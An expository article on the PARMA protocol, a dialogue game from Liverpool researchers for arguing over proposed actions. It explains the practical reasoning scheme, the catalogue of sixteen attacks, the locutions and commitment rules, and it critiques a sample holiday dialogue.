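# The PARMA protocol: a dialogue game for arguing over what to do

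## What PARMA is for and what kind of dialogue it governs

PARMA (Persuasive Argument for Multiple Agents) is a set of rules for arguing over what to do. One participant, who may be a person or a program, proposes an action and gives reasons for it. Another may question, attack or accept the proposal, and the rules determine who may make each of these moves, and when. Katie Atkinson, Trevor Bench-Capon and Peter McBurney, three computer scientists at the University of Liverpool, developed PARMA between 2003 and 2006. It is part of research on multi-agent systems, in which programs that act with some independence ("agents") must work together, and it draws heavily on the philosophy of argument.

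In their 2004 workshop paper *A Dialogue Game Protocol for Multi-Agent Argument over Proposals for Action*, Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney point out that people who build multi-agent systems typically want them to change something in the outside world, for example by bidding in an online auction or managing a utility network. Such agents have to agree on actions, and agreeing on beliefs may matter only as far as it helps them act together. Yet most work on argument had dealt with beliefs. To show the imbalance, they cite the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's *Knowing and Acting*, which has eighteen chapters on belief and one on action. They add that computer scientists had typically not distinguished between justifying a belief and justifying an action.

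Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2006) explain why the distinction matters most clearly in a later article, *Computational Representation of Practical Argument*. They argue that complete information would leave a rational agent only one choice of beliefs, but that two agents with the same information could still rationally choose different goals. For example, two guests who accept a forecast of rain may still disagree about whether to cancel a picnic, because one cares most about staying dry and the other about seeing friends. Anyone arguing for an action therefore has to address an audience with particular priorities. The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, a common design for agents, avoided this difficulty by having the designer fix the agent's plans and its way of ranking outcomes in advance. Atkinson et al. accept that this works for some systems, but they object that practical reasoning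 is open-ended, because new options and side effects turn up and people revise their preferences as they reason.

*Towards a Computational Account of Persuasion in Law* (Greenwood, Bench-Capon and McBurney, 2003) set out a standard form for proposing an action and a catalogue of ways to attack such a proposal, and applied both to legal cases. (Katie Greenwood later published as Katie Atkinson.) In 2004 the group turned this theory into rules for a dialogue, at length in a technical report, *Computational Representation of Persuasive Argument* (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney), and more briefly in the workshop paper. The journal version, *A Dialogue Game Protocol for Multi-Agent Argument over Proposals for Action* (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, 2005), kept the workshop paper's title and appeared in *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*. The 2006 article in *Synthese* connected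 the protocol to BDI agents.

### Dialogue games, locutions and commitment stores

A dialogue game is a set of rules that determine what a speaker may say at each point in a conversation and what each utterance commits the speaker to. Each type of utterance the rules allow is called a locution.

Suppose Mara tells Tom that it is raining and proposes that they take the bus. In PARMA, she has used two locutions, "state circumstances" and then "state action". The order is required because a speaker must commit to a description of the situation before proposing an action. Tom replies that it is not raining. His locution is "deny circumstances", which he can use only because Mara has committed herself to the claim that it is raining. Mara can accept the denial, which commits her to the claim that it is not raining, or reject it, in which case they have found a point on which they disagree.

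A participant's commitment store is the running record of what that participant has committed to, and everyone in the dialogue can read it. The idea goes back to the philosopher Charles Hamblin's book *Fallacies* (1970). Atkinson and colleagues follow Hamblin in treating a commitment as something the speaker must defend under attack, whether or not the speaker believes it. Mara's real reason for wanting the bus may be that her shoes hurt, but her store holds nothing about shoes, so Tom cannot attack that reason. This suits software well because, as Atkinson and colleagues note in the technical report, a program that referees the game cannot access the participants' mental states and can go only by their moves.

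### Six types of dialogue and a matrix of wishes

Rules that suit one kind of dialogue may be useless for another, so the group needed a way to classify dialogues. They took it from *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), in which the philosophers of argument Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe distinguish six types by the starting situation, the goal of the dialogue as a whole and the participants' aims.

| Type | Starting situation | Goal of the dialogue | Participants' aims |
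|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Conflicting points of view | To resolve the conflict by verbal means | To persuade the other |
| Negotiation | Conflicting interests and a need to cooperate | To make a deal | To get the best out of it for oneself |
| Inquiry | General ignorance | Knowledge and agreement | To find a proof or destroy one |
| Information-seeking | One party's ignorance | To spread knowledge and reveal positions | To gain, pass on, show or hide knowledge |
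| Deliberation | A need for action | To reach a decision | To influence the outcome |
| Eristic (a quarrel) | Conflict and antagonism | An accommodation in the relationship | To strike the other party and win in the eyes of onlookers |

Walton and Krabbe also supply a key for telling the types apart, which Walton, Atkinson and colleagues reproduce in *Argumentation in the Framework of Deliberation Dialogue*. If there is a conflict, the dialogue is a persuasion dialogue when the parties want to resolve it, a negotiation when they merely want to settle it, and a quarrel when they want neither. If there is no conflict but there is a common problem, the dialogue is an inquiry when the problem is theoretical and a deliberation when it is practical. If there is neither a conflict nor a common problem, the dialogue is information-seeking. All six types are idealised models, and a real conversation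 need not match any of them exactly.

The Liverpool group wanted something more precise than these descriptions. In *Structuring Dialogue Between the People and Their Representatives*, a 2003 paper on letters from citizens to government, Greenwood, Bench-Capon and McBurney worked out which type of dialogue can arise from each combination of the parties' initial wishes. Two parties and one action give nine combinations.

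| | B wants the action | B opposes the action | B is undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A wants the action** | Agreement | Disagreement or persuasion | B seeks a plan from A |
| **A opposes the action** | Disagreement or persuasion | Agreement | B seeks a plan from A |
| **A is undecided** | A seeks a plan from B | A seeks a plan from B | Deliberation |

Plan-seeking is the group's name for information-seeking about what to do. A claimant who asks whether it would pay to accept a part-time job is seeking a plan, assuming the department knows the answer. A citizen who writes that the government should provide better child care for working mothers falls into one of the persuasion categories, assuming current policy is not to provide it. Of the six sample letters that Greenwood and colleagues classify, three call for persuasion.

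The matrix adds to the typology by letting the parties see who would have to change position to reach agreement, and how many changes it would take. It leaves open whether opposed parties will try to persuade each other or go on disagreeing. Negotiation appears only in a larger matrix for two actions, where one party wants both actions and the other wants neither. These parties might reasonably bargain and agree to do one of the actions. But bargaining seems just as reasonable when each party wants only the action the other rejects, and the group classifies that case as persuasion without explaining why.

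### Why PARMA counts as persuasion

PARMA is for dialogues in which the participants' wishes conflict. Its designers assume that one agent already endorses an action and wants another agent to endorse it too. In the workshop paper, Atkinson and colleagues use this starting point to distinguish persuasion from negotiation and deliberation. A persuasion dialogue begins with at least one participant in favour of the proposal under discussion, which may be a proposal to do nothing. Negotiation, which concerns the division of a scarce resource, and deliberation can both begin with nobody in favour of any proposal, or before anyone has put one forward.

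A footnote in the same paper acknowledges that dialogues under PARMA would not count as persuasion in the revised typology of Walton's *The New Dialectic* (1998). Walton seems to confine persuasion there to propositions, which would exclude persuading someone to act. He later softened this position, and *Fundamentals of Critical Argumentation* (2006) counts a dispute over whether tipping is a good policy as a persuasion dialogue even though it is about actions. Kirchev, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Demonstrating the Distinctions Between Persuasion and Deliberation Dialogues*, defend the category on the simpler grounds that people persuade each other to do things every day. The disagreement was therefore about labels, and it had mostly gone away by 2006.

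The workshop paper's test doesn't fully separate persuasion from deliberation, because a deliberation may start with or without someone supporting a proposal. If Harry opens a discussion about dinner by saying he fancies Thai food, we can't tell from that alone whether he is trying to persuade the others or helping the group decide. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton (2013), in *Distinctive features of persuasion and deliberation dialogues*, look for the difference in whose criteria decide the matter. Someone whom others are trying to persuade is entitled to judge the proposal entirely by their own preferences, whereas in a deliberation no individual's preferences have that standing and the participants have to construct a shared standard as they talk.

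Their example is a pair of conversations among three people choosing a restaurant. Harry wants Thai food, George wants good food at the lowest total cost, and Jane wants good food that is also healthy. In the persuasion version, Harry proposes the Thai Palace and has to satisfy the other two. He says a colleague praised the cooking, and tells Jane that Thai food has lots of vegetables. George objects that they would need a cab, at about ten dollars each. But a meal costs fifteen dollars at the Thai Palace and twenty-five at La Zingara, the Italian restaurant, so the total cost is about the same. George and Jane give in, and the three go to the Thai Palace.

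In the deliberation version, the three have the same tastes and open with the same question, but nobody argues for a particular restaurant. Instead, they mention features that might matter, and a feature joins the shared standard when a second person endorses it. Good food, atmosphere and wine are added this way, but Thai cuisine, the one thing Harry privately cares about, is not. Two restaurants meet the standard, so Harry suggests distance as the tie-breaker, and they go to La Zingara. The type of dialogue has changed the outcome, although everyone's preferences are the same.

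This case fits poorly with the matrix of wishes, which reserves deliberation for two undecided parties. All three diners already have a favourite when they start deliberating, so the matrix would class them as disagreeing. Their conversation is still a deliberation because none of them has committed to defending a favourite. Commitment therefore seems to be a better test than private preference, and it is the only one of the two that an outside observer might be able to apply.

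None of this moves PARMA out of the persuasion class. *Distinctive features of persuasion and deliberation dialogues* does not cite the PARMA papers, so the comparison has to rest on PARMA's rules, which fit fairly well. A proponent commits to one definite action and must defend it, and the opponent may reject it because of different values. The roles fit less closely. The 2013 analysis has a persuader who supplies information and a persuadee who judges, whereas PARMA gives both parties the same locutions and gives neither the last word. Walton and colleagues distinguish a "dissent", in which one side has something to prove and the other only doubts it, from a "dispute", in which each side has its own claim to establish. PARMA accommodates both, since an attacker may just deny part of a proposal or may go on to state an alternative.

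Some evidence supports the distinction between persuasion and deliberation. Felton and Crowell compared the persuasive and deliberative dialogues of novice and experienced arguers and report that their results confirm the theoretical distinctions. Kirchev and colleagues wrote a program that shows the two restaurant conversations side by side, along with the commitments that build up in each. They first had to fix the 2013 rules, because one condition allowed some speakers to make claims only about restaurants they already found acceptable, so those speakers could not object to the others. The program steps through fixed sequences of moves, so it shows that both sets of rules can be run, but not whether agents choosing their own moves would follow them.

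### Nested dialogues and shifts

Few real conversations stay within one type of dialogue. Atkinson and colleagues observe in the technical report that a single debate may contain persuasion, information-seeking and antagonism. In a nested dialogue, the parties break off, hold a dialogue of another type and then return with the result. For example, if none of the three diners knew whether Thai food was healthy, Harry could ask someone who did and then resume his case to Jane.

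In a shift, by contrast, the conversation changes to another type and stays that way. Some shifts are sensible, as when a group that can't reach consensus starts to negotiate. Others are a kind of cheating, and *Distinctive features of persuasion and deliberation dialogues* discusses several. A persuader who realises that the proposal fails the other person's criteria may suggest that they all think about what is best for the group. If the other person doesn't notice, the persuader escapes the burden of proof and gains an equal say in the decision. The reverse shift can hold people to more than they meant. When Jane says during the deliberation that a third restaurant lacks atmosphere, she commits herself only to being willing to have atmosphere in the shared standard, but in a persuasion dialogue the same remark would commit her to rejecting any restaurant without it.

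PARMA depends on nesting because the disagreements that arise under it are of different kinds. Mara and Tom should settle their dispute about the rain by looking outside, which is a small inquiry, rather than by more persuasion. Atkinson and colleagues state in the 2006 article that resolving such a disagreement requires entering a different dialogue game, and they give inquiry as an example. The protocol has no locution for opening one. Once a participant rejects a denial, the disagreement is on record and the parties have to resolve it in a separate dialogue. Greenwood and colleagues had already pointed to a possible remedy, a general formal framework for combining different types of dialogue that McBurney and Simon Parsons published in 2002.

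## How a proposal for action is stated and attacked

Most philosophical accounts of reasoning about action start from the practical syllogism, a form of argument going back to Aristotle in which a person infers what to do from a goal and a means of reaching it. In the 2006 article, Atkinson and colleagues illustrate it with an example from the philosopher Anthony Kenny. A traveller has to be in London at 4.15 and the 2.30 train would get there by then, so the traveller decides to catch it.

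Aristotle presented such arguments as deductions, but someone can accept both premises here and reasonably reject the conclusion. There may be another way to get to London by 4.15. Catching the train may prevent the traveller from doing something more important. The journey may have side effects bad enough for the traveller to give up the goal.

The philosopher John Searle considered a stronger version in *Rationality in Action* (2001), but it didn't satisfy him. Its premises are that, all things considered, the traveller wants this goal and this action is the best way to achieve it. Atkinson and colleagues object that nobody has the information or the reasoning power to consider all things. They also agree with Searle that people usually work out what they think best during practical reasoning, so the argument can't start from a finished ranking.

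Their solution is to ask less of the argument. They treat it as presumptive, meaning that it gives a reason to act which stands until someone raises a challenge that the proponent can't answer. This idea comes from Douglas Walton's *Argumentation Schemes for Presumptive Reasoning* (1996), which pairs common patterns of argument, or argument schemes, with critical questions, the standard challenges to each pattern. The scheme that the Liverpool group borrowed runs as follows: agent *a* has goal G, doing A is sufficient for *a* to achieve G, and so *a* ought to do A. Walton gives four critical questions for it:

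- Are there other ways to achieve G?
- Is it possible to do A?
- Does *a* have other goals to take into account?
- Does A have other consequences to take into account?

Except for the one about possibility, these questions match the three faults in Kenny's example. Walton also has a version in which A is necessary for G, but the group sets it aside as the special case where there is no other way to achieve G. Atkinson (2005) notes in her doctoral thesis, *What Should We Do?*, that an earlier version of Walton's account had a fifth question, about whether the action is acceptable or the best alternative. The group built on the later version, so none of its questions is directly about whether an action is the best one.

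### Why the goal had to be split

Atkinson and colleagues kept Walton's approach but thought his notion of a goal was ambiguous. In their example, a traveller in Liverpool wants to say goodbye to a friend who is about to leave for Australia. The friend will be in London, 200 miles away, until 4.30, and the traveller decides to take the 1.30 train, which arrives at 4.15.

She could justify this by saying that she wants to be in London before 4.30. Anyone suggesting an alternative then has to find another way of getting her there, such as driving. But she could also say that she wants to see her friend before he goes, in which case she needn't go to London at all, because she could meet him at Heathrow Airport. Or she could say that friendship requires her to see him, in which case a phone call and an apology might be enough instead of a meeting.

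The group therefore replaced Walton's goal with a state, a goal and a value. The state is the whole situation that the action leads to, including effects that nobody wanted. The goal is the part of that situation that Mara wants, and the value is her reason for wanting it. Keeping values separate allows people to agree on a goal for different reasons.

The same thing can be a goal in one argument and a value in another. In Atkinson's example, good health is a value if the goal is to cure a patient, but may itself be a goal if the value is a long life. Two people could therefore set out the same reasoning differently, and an objection to the goal in one version would be an objection to the value in the other.

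### The scheme and its notation

The full practical reasoning scheme has five elements:

- in circumstances R,
- we should do action A,
- which will bring about new circumstances S,
- which realise a goal G,
- which promotes a value V.

A proposal set out in this way is called a position. In Mara's position, R is that she is in Liverpool and her friend is in London until 4.30, A is taking the 1.30 train, S is the situation at 4.15, G is seeing her friend before he leaves, and V is friendship. If an action realises several goals or promotes several values, the proponent gives a separate argument for each. The same form can also justify a past action.

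To make the scheme precise, Atkinson and colleagues assume some finite sets and two ways of connecting their members:

- **Acts** contains the possible actions, A, B and so on.
- **Props** contains propositions, each of which may be true or false.
- **States** contains states of the world, R, S, T and so on. Each state assigns true or false to every proposition in Props.
- **Goals** contains formulae built from those propositions, such as G and H.
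- **Values** contains values, v, w and so on.
- **apply**(A, R, S) means that doing A in state R results in state S.
- **value**(G) gives a value and a sign, which is + if G promotes the value, − if G demotes it and = if G leaves it unaffected.

Four statements must then hold for the argument to be valid:

1. R is the case.
2. apply(A, R, S): doing A in R leads to S.
3. S ⊨ G: the goal G is true in state S.
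4. value(G) = ⟨v, +⟩: G promotes the value v.

These statements are necessary for the argument, but they don't imply its conclusion. Classical logic can't express the "should" in the scheme, and all four statements could be true of the 1.30 train even if Mara would do better to phone. Many of the attacks therefore don't dispute any of the four.

Another flaw in the notation is that each goal can affect only one value, because value(G) returns a single pair, yet the authors say that a goal may promote several. The version for software agents in Atkinson's thesis avoids the problem by listing each combination of a value and a desire separately.

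### From four questions to sixteen

Splitting the goal increases the number of Walton's questions. For instance, the question about "other ways to achieve G" becomes three questions, about other ways to reach the same state, the same goal or the same value. The group also added three questions because Walton's scheme assumes that the agent is right about the situation and about what the action will do. These three are also split into more specific questions.

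| Original question | Questions it becomes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Are there other ways to achieve G? (Walton) | Could something else produce the same consequences? Realise the same goal? Promote the same value? | 3 |
| Is A possible? (Walton) | Unchanged | 1 |
| Are there other goals to consider? (Walton) | Would A promote some other value? Would A rule out another action that would promote some other value? | 2 |
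| Are there other consequences to consider? (Walton) | Does A have a side effect that demotes V? One that demotes some other value? | 2 |
| Will A bring about G in these circumstances? (new) | Is R possible? Is R true? Does A lead to S? Does S include G? | 4 |
| Does G promote V? (new) | Does G promote V? Is V a legitimate value? | 2 |
| Is G possible? (new) | Is S possible? Is G possible? | 2 |

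### The attacks

In a persuasion dialogue, an opponent asks these questions to object, so the group restates them as attacks, each with a formal condition. The numbers below come from the 2006 article.

**Denied premises (attacks 1 to 4).** The opponent denies one of the four statements. In attack 1 the opponent denies that R is the case, for example by telling Mara that her friend left London this morning. In attack 2 the opponent denies that the action leads to S, in attack 3 that S includes the goal, and in attack 4 that the goal promotes the value. The order matters because discussing what an action will do is pointless until both sides agree on the current situation.

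Attack 3 covers only disagreements over logic or wording, such as whether Mara waving at her friend through a taxi window counts as seeing him. A state assigns a truth value to every proposition, including whether Mara sees her friend. Someone who thinks she will reach London and still miss him is therefore using attack 2, because they disagree about which state the train leads to. Atkinson and colleagues accordingly class attack 3 as a dispute about representation.

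In attacks 5 to 7, the opponent points to an alternative way of getting what the proponent wants. In attack 5, another action leads to the same state S. In attack 6, there is an action B, different from A, such that apply(B, R, T) and T ⊨ G, as when meeting at Heathrow leads to a different state in which Mara still sees her friend. In attack 7a, the other action realises a different goal that promotes the same value, as the phone call does. Attack 5 is hard to use if the participants describe the world in any detail. Driving to London, for example, would leave Mara's car there, so unless they ignore the car, driving leads to a different state and the objection becomes attack 6.

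In attack 7b, the opponent agrees that the action promotes the value, but says it does so through a different goal. Mara's trip might honour the friendship because she took the trouble to travel, rather than because she saw her friend. This objection matters when people justify a past action and mean to use it as a precedent, as lawyers do, because the reason they settle on will affect later cases. It would be pointless if the only question were whether to catch the train.

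**Side effects (attacks 8 to 10).** The opponent names another goal H that the action would also realise. A goal here is any relevant feature of the new state, welcome or not. In attack 8, H demotes the value that the proponent appealed to, as when Mara would have to miss another friend's birthday. In attack 9, H demotes a different value w, so S ⊨ H and value(H) = ⟨w, −⟩. For example, the ticket may cost more than Mara can afford, which demotes thrift. Someone who uses attack 10 agrees with the action but for the sake of a different value, perhaps because Mara could see an exhibition while she is in London.

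These categories are easy to confuse. In a medical example from the 2006 article, one software agent proposes aspirin to reduce blood clotting and so promote safety. Another objects that aspirin could cause dangerous acidity in a patient with a history of gastritis, which would demote safety. Atkinson and colleagues label this attack 9, but by their own definitions it is attack 8, because both arguments concern the same value.

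**Interference with other actions (attack 11).** The opponent says that the action would interfere with promoting some other value w. In attack 11a, there is an action B with apply(B, R, T), T ⊨ H and value(H) = ⟨w, +⟩, but there is no state X such that apply(A&B, R, X). B would promote w, but nobody can do both A and B. For example, Mara might have a job interview in Liverpool at three o'clock. In attack 11b, the state that the action produces is incompatible with one particular goal that would promote w, and in 11c it is incompatible with every such goal.

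**Impossible elements (attacks 12 to 16).** The opponent denies that the action, the circumstances, the consequences, the goal or the value exists. An opponent could use attack 12, that the action A is not in Acts, if there were no 1.30 train. Someone who doesn't recognise the value v as legitimate could use attack 16, that v is not in Values.

The word "impossible" is a little misleading when applied to circumstances and consequences. In the 2004 papers, *n* propositions give 2ⁿ states, one for each combination of true and false. An opponent can therefore reject a state as impossible only if it involves a proposition outside the shared vocabulary. Atkinson's thesis makes this explicit for software agents, which may attack circumstances containing a proposition that is meaningless to them.

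### Variants and counts

An opponent can make each of the first four attacks as a bare denial or add information to it. Atkinson and colleagues say that the resulting variants differ in force. Attack 2 has the most variants. In the table, T is the state the opponent thinks the action will really lead to, and H is a goal that T realises.

| Variant | What the opponent adds to the denial | Example |
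|---|---|---|
| 2a | Nothing | The 1.30 won't get you there by 4.15. |
| 2b | A leads to T instead | It arrives at 5.15. |
| 2c | T does not realise G | It arrives at 5.15, and he'll have gone. |
| 2d | H does not promote v | You'll only see his brother, which does nothing for this friendship. |
| 2e | H demotes v | He'll miss his flight waiting for you, which will damage the friendship. |
| 2f | H promotes another value w | You'll just get a night out in London, which would be fun. |
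| 2g | H demotes another value w | You'll be stuck overnight and have to pay for a hotel. |

The table follows Atkinson's thesis, which allows any goal in variants 2d to 2g. In the 2004 papers and the 2006 article, these variants concern only the proponent's own goal G. The thesis version is better, because an opponent who thinks that G doesn't promote v can already say so with attack 4. Later variants convey more than a bare denial, but they aren't always more hostile. For example, someone who uses 2f gives Mara a new reason to take the train.

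Atkinson and colleagues list the same fifteen attacks in the 2004 workshop paper and that year's technical report, but the 2006 article and the thesis have sixteen. The extra one comes from splitting attack 13, which in 2004 covered both impossible circumstances and impossible consequences. The 2006 article lists these separately as attacks 13 and 14 and renumbers the last two as 15 and 16. It also moves the attack about a different goal for the same value from 10a to 7b. All the versions contain 34 variants, counting an attack with only one form as one variant. The thesis also swaps attacks 12 and 13, so that impossible circumstances come before an impossible action, and renumbers the critical questions to match the attacks.

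### How complete the list is

In the workshop paper, Atkinson and colleagues say they believe their list of rational attacks is comprehensive. They offer no proof, but the belief is plausible for objections that the notation can express. The list has an attack for each of the four statements and each of the five elements. It also covers side effects well. Any further goal that the action realises may promote the proponent's value (attack 7b), demote it (8), promote a different value (10) or demote a different value (9).

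Real arguments often leave out parts of the scheme, which makes them harder to attack. In the technical report, Atkinson and colleagues discuss an example from the debate before the 2003 war, "We should invade Iraq to depose Saddam". The speaker states an action and a result but not the goal or the value. This can be good tactics, since listeners can supply whatever values they already hold. But an opponent who replies that Saddam has no weapons of mass destruction is guessing at the speaker's goal and may start an irrelevant argument. PARMA therefore needs locutions for asking about the missing parts as well as for attacking.

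More seriously, the scheme leaves out some subjects altogether. The workshop paper and the 2006 article both name time, uncertainty about consequences, and obligations and moral arguments as omissions. People raise objections of all these kinds, so the list of attacks is comprehensive only for simplified arguments.

Time is perhaps the easiest to work around. An opponent can propose a later train as a different action. But an opponent who thinks a benefit will come too late, or won't last, can say so only if the participants have already included times in their propositions.

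Uncertainty is harder to express because apply(A, R, S) has no place for a probability. If the 1.30 is late one day in four, a careful opponent would neither accept nor deny that it leads to S. The signs attached to values cause a similar problem, since an opponent can say that a phone call would also promote friendship, but not that it would promote it less than a visit would. The 2006 article's design for software agents fixes the problem with signs by replacing each one with a number between −1 and 1.

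Atkinson outlines a way to add time and uncertainty. An agent attaches to each belief a time and a degree of certainty from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true), and acts only if its certainty passes a threshold. In her example, a card game with a single suit, an agent can bet 10 that the next card will be higher than the last, and stands to gain 30. The threshold is 0.33. The agent bets when a 9 is showing, because four of the twelve remaining cards are higher, but not when a 10 is showing, because only three are. An opponent who objects that the next card may not be higher is using attack 1a, and whether the objection succeeds now depends on the threshold.

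Atkinson acknowledges that the outline needs more work. A bet with these payoffs breaks even at a probability of one quarter, so it isn't clear why the threshold should be a third. The example also treats a one-in-three chance as a certainty of 0.33, although on her scale any positive number means the agent leans towards believing the claim.

The outline doesn't cover obligations, although the technical report's examples include the argument that invading Iraq would breach international law. The nearest fit is attack 9, which would treat the breach as a side effect that demotes respect for the law. An audience that cares more about security than legality could then accept the objection and still support the war. Someone who believes the law forbids the invasion whatever its benefits cannot express that view in these terms.

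## The locutions, the commitments they create and their formal meaning

Every utterance in PARMA has an inner and an outer layer. The inner layer is the content, such as the claim that it is raining. The outer layer is the locution, which shows whether the speaker is stating that content, asking about it or denying it. Atkinson and colleagues took this design from existing languages for messages between agents, and their 2006 article lists 25 locutions in five classes:

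| Control | State | Ask | Deny | Deny existence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| enter dialogue | state circumstances(R) | ask circumstances(R) | deny circumstances(R) | deny initial circumstances exist(R) |
| leave dialogue | state action(A) | ask action(A) | deny action(A) | deny action exists(A) |
| turn finished | state consequences(A, R, S) | ask consequences(A, R, S) | deny consequences(A, R, S) | deny resultant state exists(S) |
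| accept denial | state logical consequences(S, G) | ask logical consequences(S, G) | deny logical consequences(S, G) | deny goal exists(G) |
| reject denial | state purpose(G, V, D) | ask purpose(G, V, D) | deny purpose(G, V, D) | deny value exists(V) |

A speaker uses "state logical consequences" to claim that the new state S includes the goal G. In the purpose locutions, D is the direction in which G affects the value V. D+ means that G promotes V, and D− means that G demotes it. A speaker can make several moves before using "turn finished", which swaps the roles of speaker and hearer.

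### Conditions and commitments

The group defines each locution by its pre-conditions, which must hold before someone utters it, and its post-conditions, which hold afterwards. Computer scientists call a definition of this kind an axiomatic semantics. The 2006 article gives these conditions for five of the locutions:

| Locution | Pre-conditions | Post-conditions |
|---|---|---|
| state action(A) | The speaker has entered the dialogue and is committed to R and to R ∈ States | The speaker is committed to A and to A ∈ Acts |
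| state consequences(A, R, S) | The speaker has entered the dialogue and is committed to R, R ∈ States, A and A ∈ Acts | The speaker is committed to apply(A, R, S) and to S ∈ States |
| deny circumstances(R) | Both parties have entered the dialogue, and the hearer is committed to R and to R ∈ States | The speaker is committed to the denial of R |
| accept denial | The hearer has attacked an element of the speaker's position | The speaker is committed to the negation of the element that the hearer denied |
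| reject denial | The hearer has attacked an element of the speaker's position | The parties have reached a disagreement |

Each "state" locution requires the commitments from all the earlier ones, so Mara has to set out her circumstances, action, consequences, goal and value in that order. Each also adds two commitments, one to the claim itself and one to the existence of whatever it introduces, so a full position puts ten commitments in her store. The "deny existence" locutions attack the commitments to existence. Tom can say that there is no 1.30 train because Mara committed herself to A ∈ Acts when she proposed catching it.

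A denial depends mostly on the hearer's commitments. Tom can use "deny purpose" only when all ten commitments are in Mara's store, but he needs no commitments of his own.

Withdrawing a claim is harder. "Accept denial" adds the negation of a claim to the speaker's store, but its post-condition doesn't remove the original claim, so Mara could end up committed both to rain and to no rain. The record format in the technical report could avoid this. It gives each commitment a status of 1 (for), −1 (against) or 0 (neither), so accepting a denial could change a 1 to −1. But nobody can withdraw a claim that the other side hasn't attacked. PARMA therefore has almost the same limitation as FIPA ACL, a standard language for messages between agents, whose lack of a retraction move Atkinson reports as a criticism in her thesis.

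Atkinson describes these conditions as one fairly strict version of several possible. She makes them slightly stricter by also requiring the hearer to have entered the dialogue before the speaker can state anything.

### Building attacks from locutions

An attack is one or more locutions. These examples use the numbering of the 2006 article:

| Attack | Locutions |
|---|---|
| 1a: the circumstances are wrong | deny circumstances(R) |
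| 1b: the circumstances are Q instead | deny circumstances(R), state circumstances(Q) |
| 2b: the action leads to T instead | deny consequences(A, R, S), state consequences(A, R, T) |
| 6: another action realises the same goal | state action(B), state consequences(B, R, T), state logical consequences(T, G) |
| 9: a side effect demotes another value | state consequences(A, R, S), state logical consequences(S, H), state purpose(H, W, D−) |
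| 12: the action is impossible | deny action exists(A) |

The longest attack, 11a, takes six locutions. The pre-conditions often determine the order of locutions within an attack, although Atkinson and colleagues say that the order doesn't matter. In attack 6, for example, the speaker must be committed to B before stating its consequences.

Attacks 5 to 10 contain no denial, which leaves the target without a suitable reply. If Tom points out that Mara could meet her friend at Heathrow, he hasn't denied anything she said, so it isn't clear what "accept denial" would commit her to.

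### A holiday dialogue

The technical report includes a sample dialogue of 25 moves between two people planning a summer holiday. One wants to lie on a beach and the other wants to ski. In the first seven moves, they agree to book that weekend (R1), the sunbather suggests a Greek island (A1) and the skier suggests skiing (A2). The skier's store then contains R1, A2 and the matching commitments to existence.

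The skier then completes a position. Skiing would take them to a ski resort (S1), where there would be lots to do day and night (G1), so they would have a good time (V1). The sunbather replies with attack 6, saying that a beach resort in Greece (S2) would also have lots to do, and adds that sunshine is relaxing. The skier then uses attack 9, saying that they took a similar holiday last year, so this one would be just the same (G3), and that the skier wants a change (V3).

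Atkinson and colleagues print the commitment stores only for the opening moves, but the post-conditions determine what the later ones add:

| Move | Speaker | Locutions | New commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Skier | state consequences(A2, R1, S1) | apply(A2, R1, S1); S1 ∈ States |
| 9 | Skier | state logical consequences(S1, G1) | S1 ⊨ G1; G1 ∈ Goals |
| 10 | Skier | state purpose(G1, V1, D+) | G1 promotes V1; V1 ∈ Values |
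| 11 (attack 6) | Sunbather | state action(A1), state consequences(A1, R1, S2), state logical consequences(S2, G1) | apply(A1, R1, S2); S2 ∈ States; S2 ⊨ G1; G1 ∈ Goals |
| 15 (attack 9) | Skier | state consequences(A1, R1, S3), state logical consequences(S3, G3), state purpose(G3, V3, D−) | apply(A1, R1, S3); S3 ∈ States; S3 ⊨ G3; G3 ∈ Goals; G3 demotes V3; V3 ∈ Values |

After move 11, both players are committed to G1 as a goal, but their commitment stores show that they disagree about how to reach it.

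The transcript contains some errors. A separate history of the dialogue confirms who made the first seven moves, but it ends there. Each move shown above fits its named speaker. But move 16, which the transcript attributes to the skier, must be the sunbather's, because it objects that skiing means cold weather and the speaker wants a holiday in the sun. The transcript also labels move 17 as attack 9, but the move gives an extra reason for skiing, which fits attack 10.

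In move 15, the skier uses attack 9, which is supposed to add a side effect to the state the proponent described, but names a new state, S3, instead of the sunbather's S2. Since a state assigns a truth value to every proposition, this looks more like a disagreement about the action's result, which would be attack 2. The transcript seems to use each state symbol for one aspect of the outcome.

### Testing the rules as printed

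Move 15 also breaks the rules. The skier must be committed to the Greek holiday before stating its consequences, but has never been committed to it. Move 20 breaks the rules in the same way, because the sunbather objects that skiing is expensive but becomes committed to skiing only at move 24.

An objector who worked around this by stating the action first would be making the move that concedes the argument, since "state action" is also how the sunbather finally agrees to ski. If A in the pre-conditions means the action under attack, the problem affects 21 of the 34 variants of attack, including every one that raises a side effect of the proposed action. A simple repair would be to let the hearer's commitment to A satisfy the condition, as it does for denials.

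Attacks 2c and 11a would still fail after this repair. In attack 2c, Tom says that the train arrives at 5.15 and that Mara's friend will have gone by then. The second part uses "deny logical consequences(T, G)", which requires Mara to have claimed that she would see her friend in T, but she claimed this only about S. Tom could instead state that T includes not-G, as attack 11b does with another goal. Attack 11a has a similar fault, because it denies a consequence of doing A and B together that the proponent need not have asserted.

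Each "ask" locution obliges the hearer to reply with the matching "state" locution or with "don't know", which isn't among the 25 locutions and has no conditions of its own. The state diagram in the technical report adds another unlisted reply, "refuse to answer", which Atkinson leaves out. The matching "state" locution may also be illegal when the question is asked. If Mara has only proposed the bus and Tom asks for her purpose, she can't state it until she has stated the consequences and the goal, so her only immediate reply is "don't know", even if she knows why she wants the bus.

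A speaker may ask for an action only if they are not already committed to one on the same topic. Yet in the holiday dialogue, the sunbather suggests a Greek island at move 5 and asks for the skier's suggestion at move 6, and the history records the question as legal. Either the program applied looser conditions than the printed ones, or "topic" has a narrower meaning than it appears to.

The 2006 article gives conditions for 24 of its 25 locutions, all except "deny action(A)", which none of the attacks uses. Atkinson's thesis has the same omission, and her design for the Java program that enforced the rules has no method for this move. The locution may be listed only to complete the pattern. Without it, a participant can't just refuse a proposal but has to object to some part of the reasoning behind it, which suits a protocol for rational persuasion.

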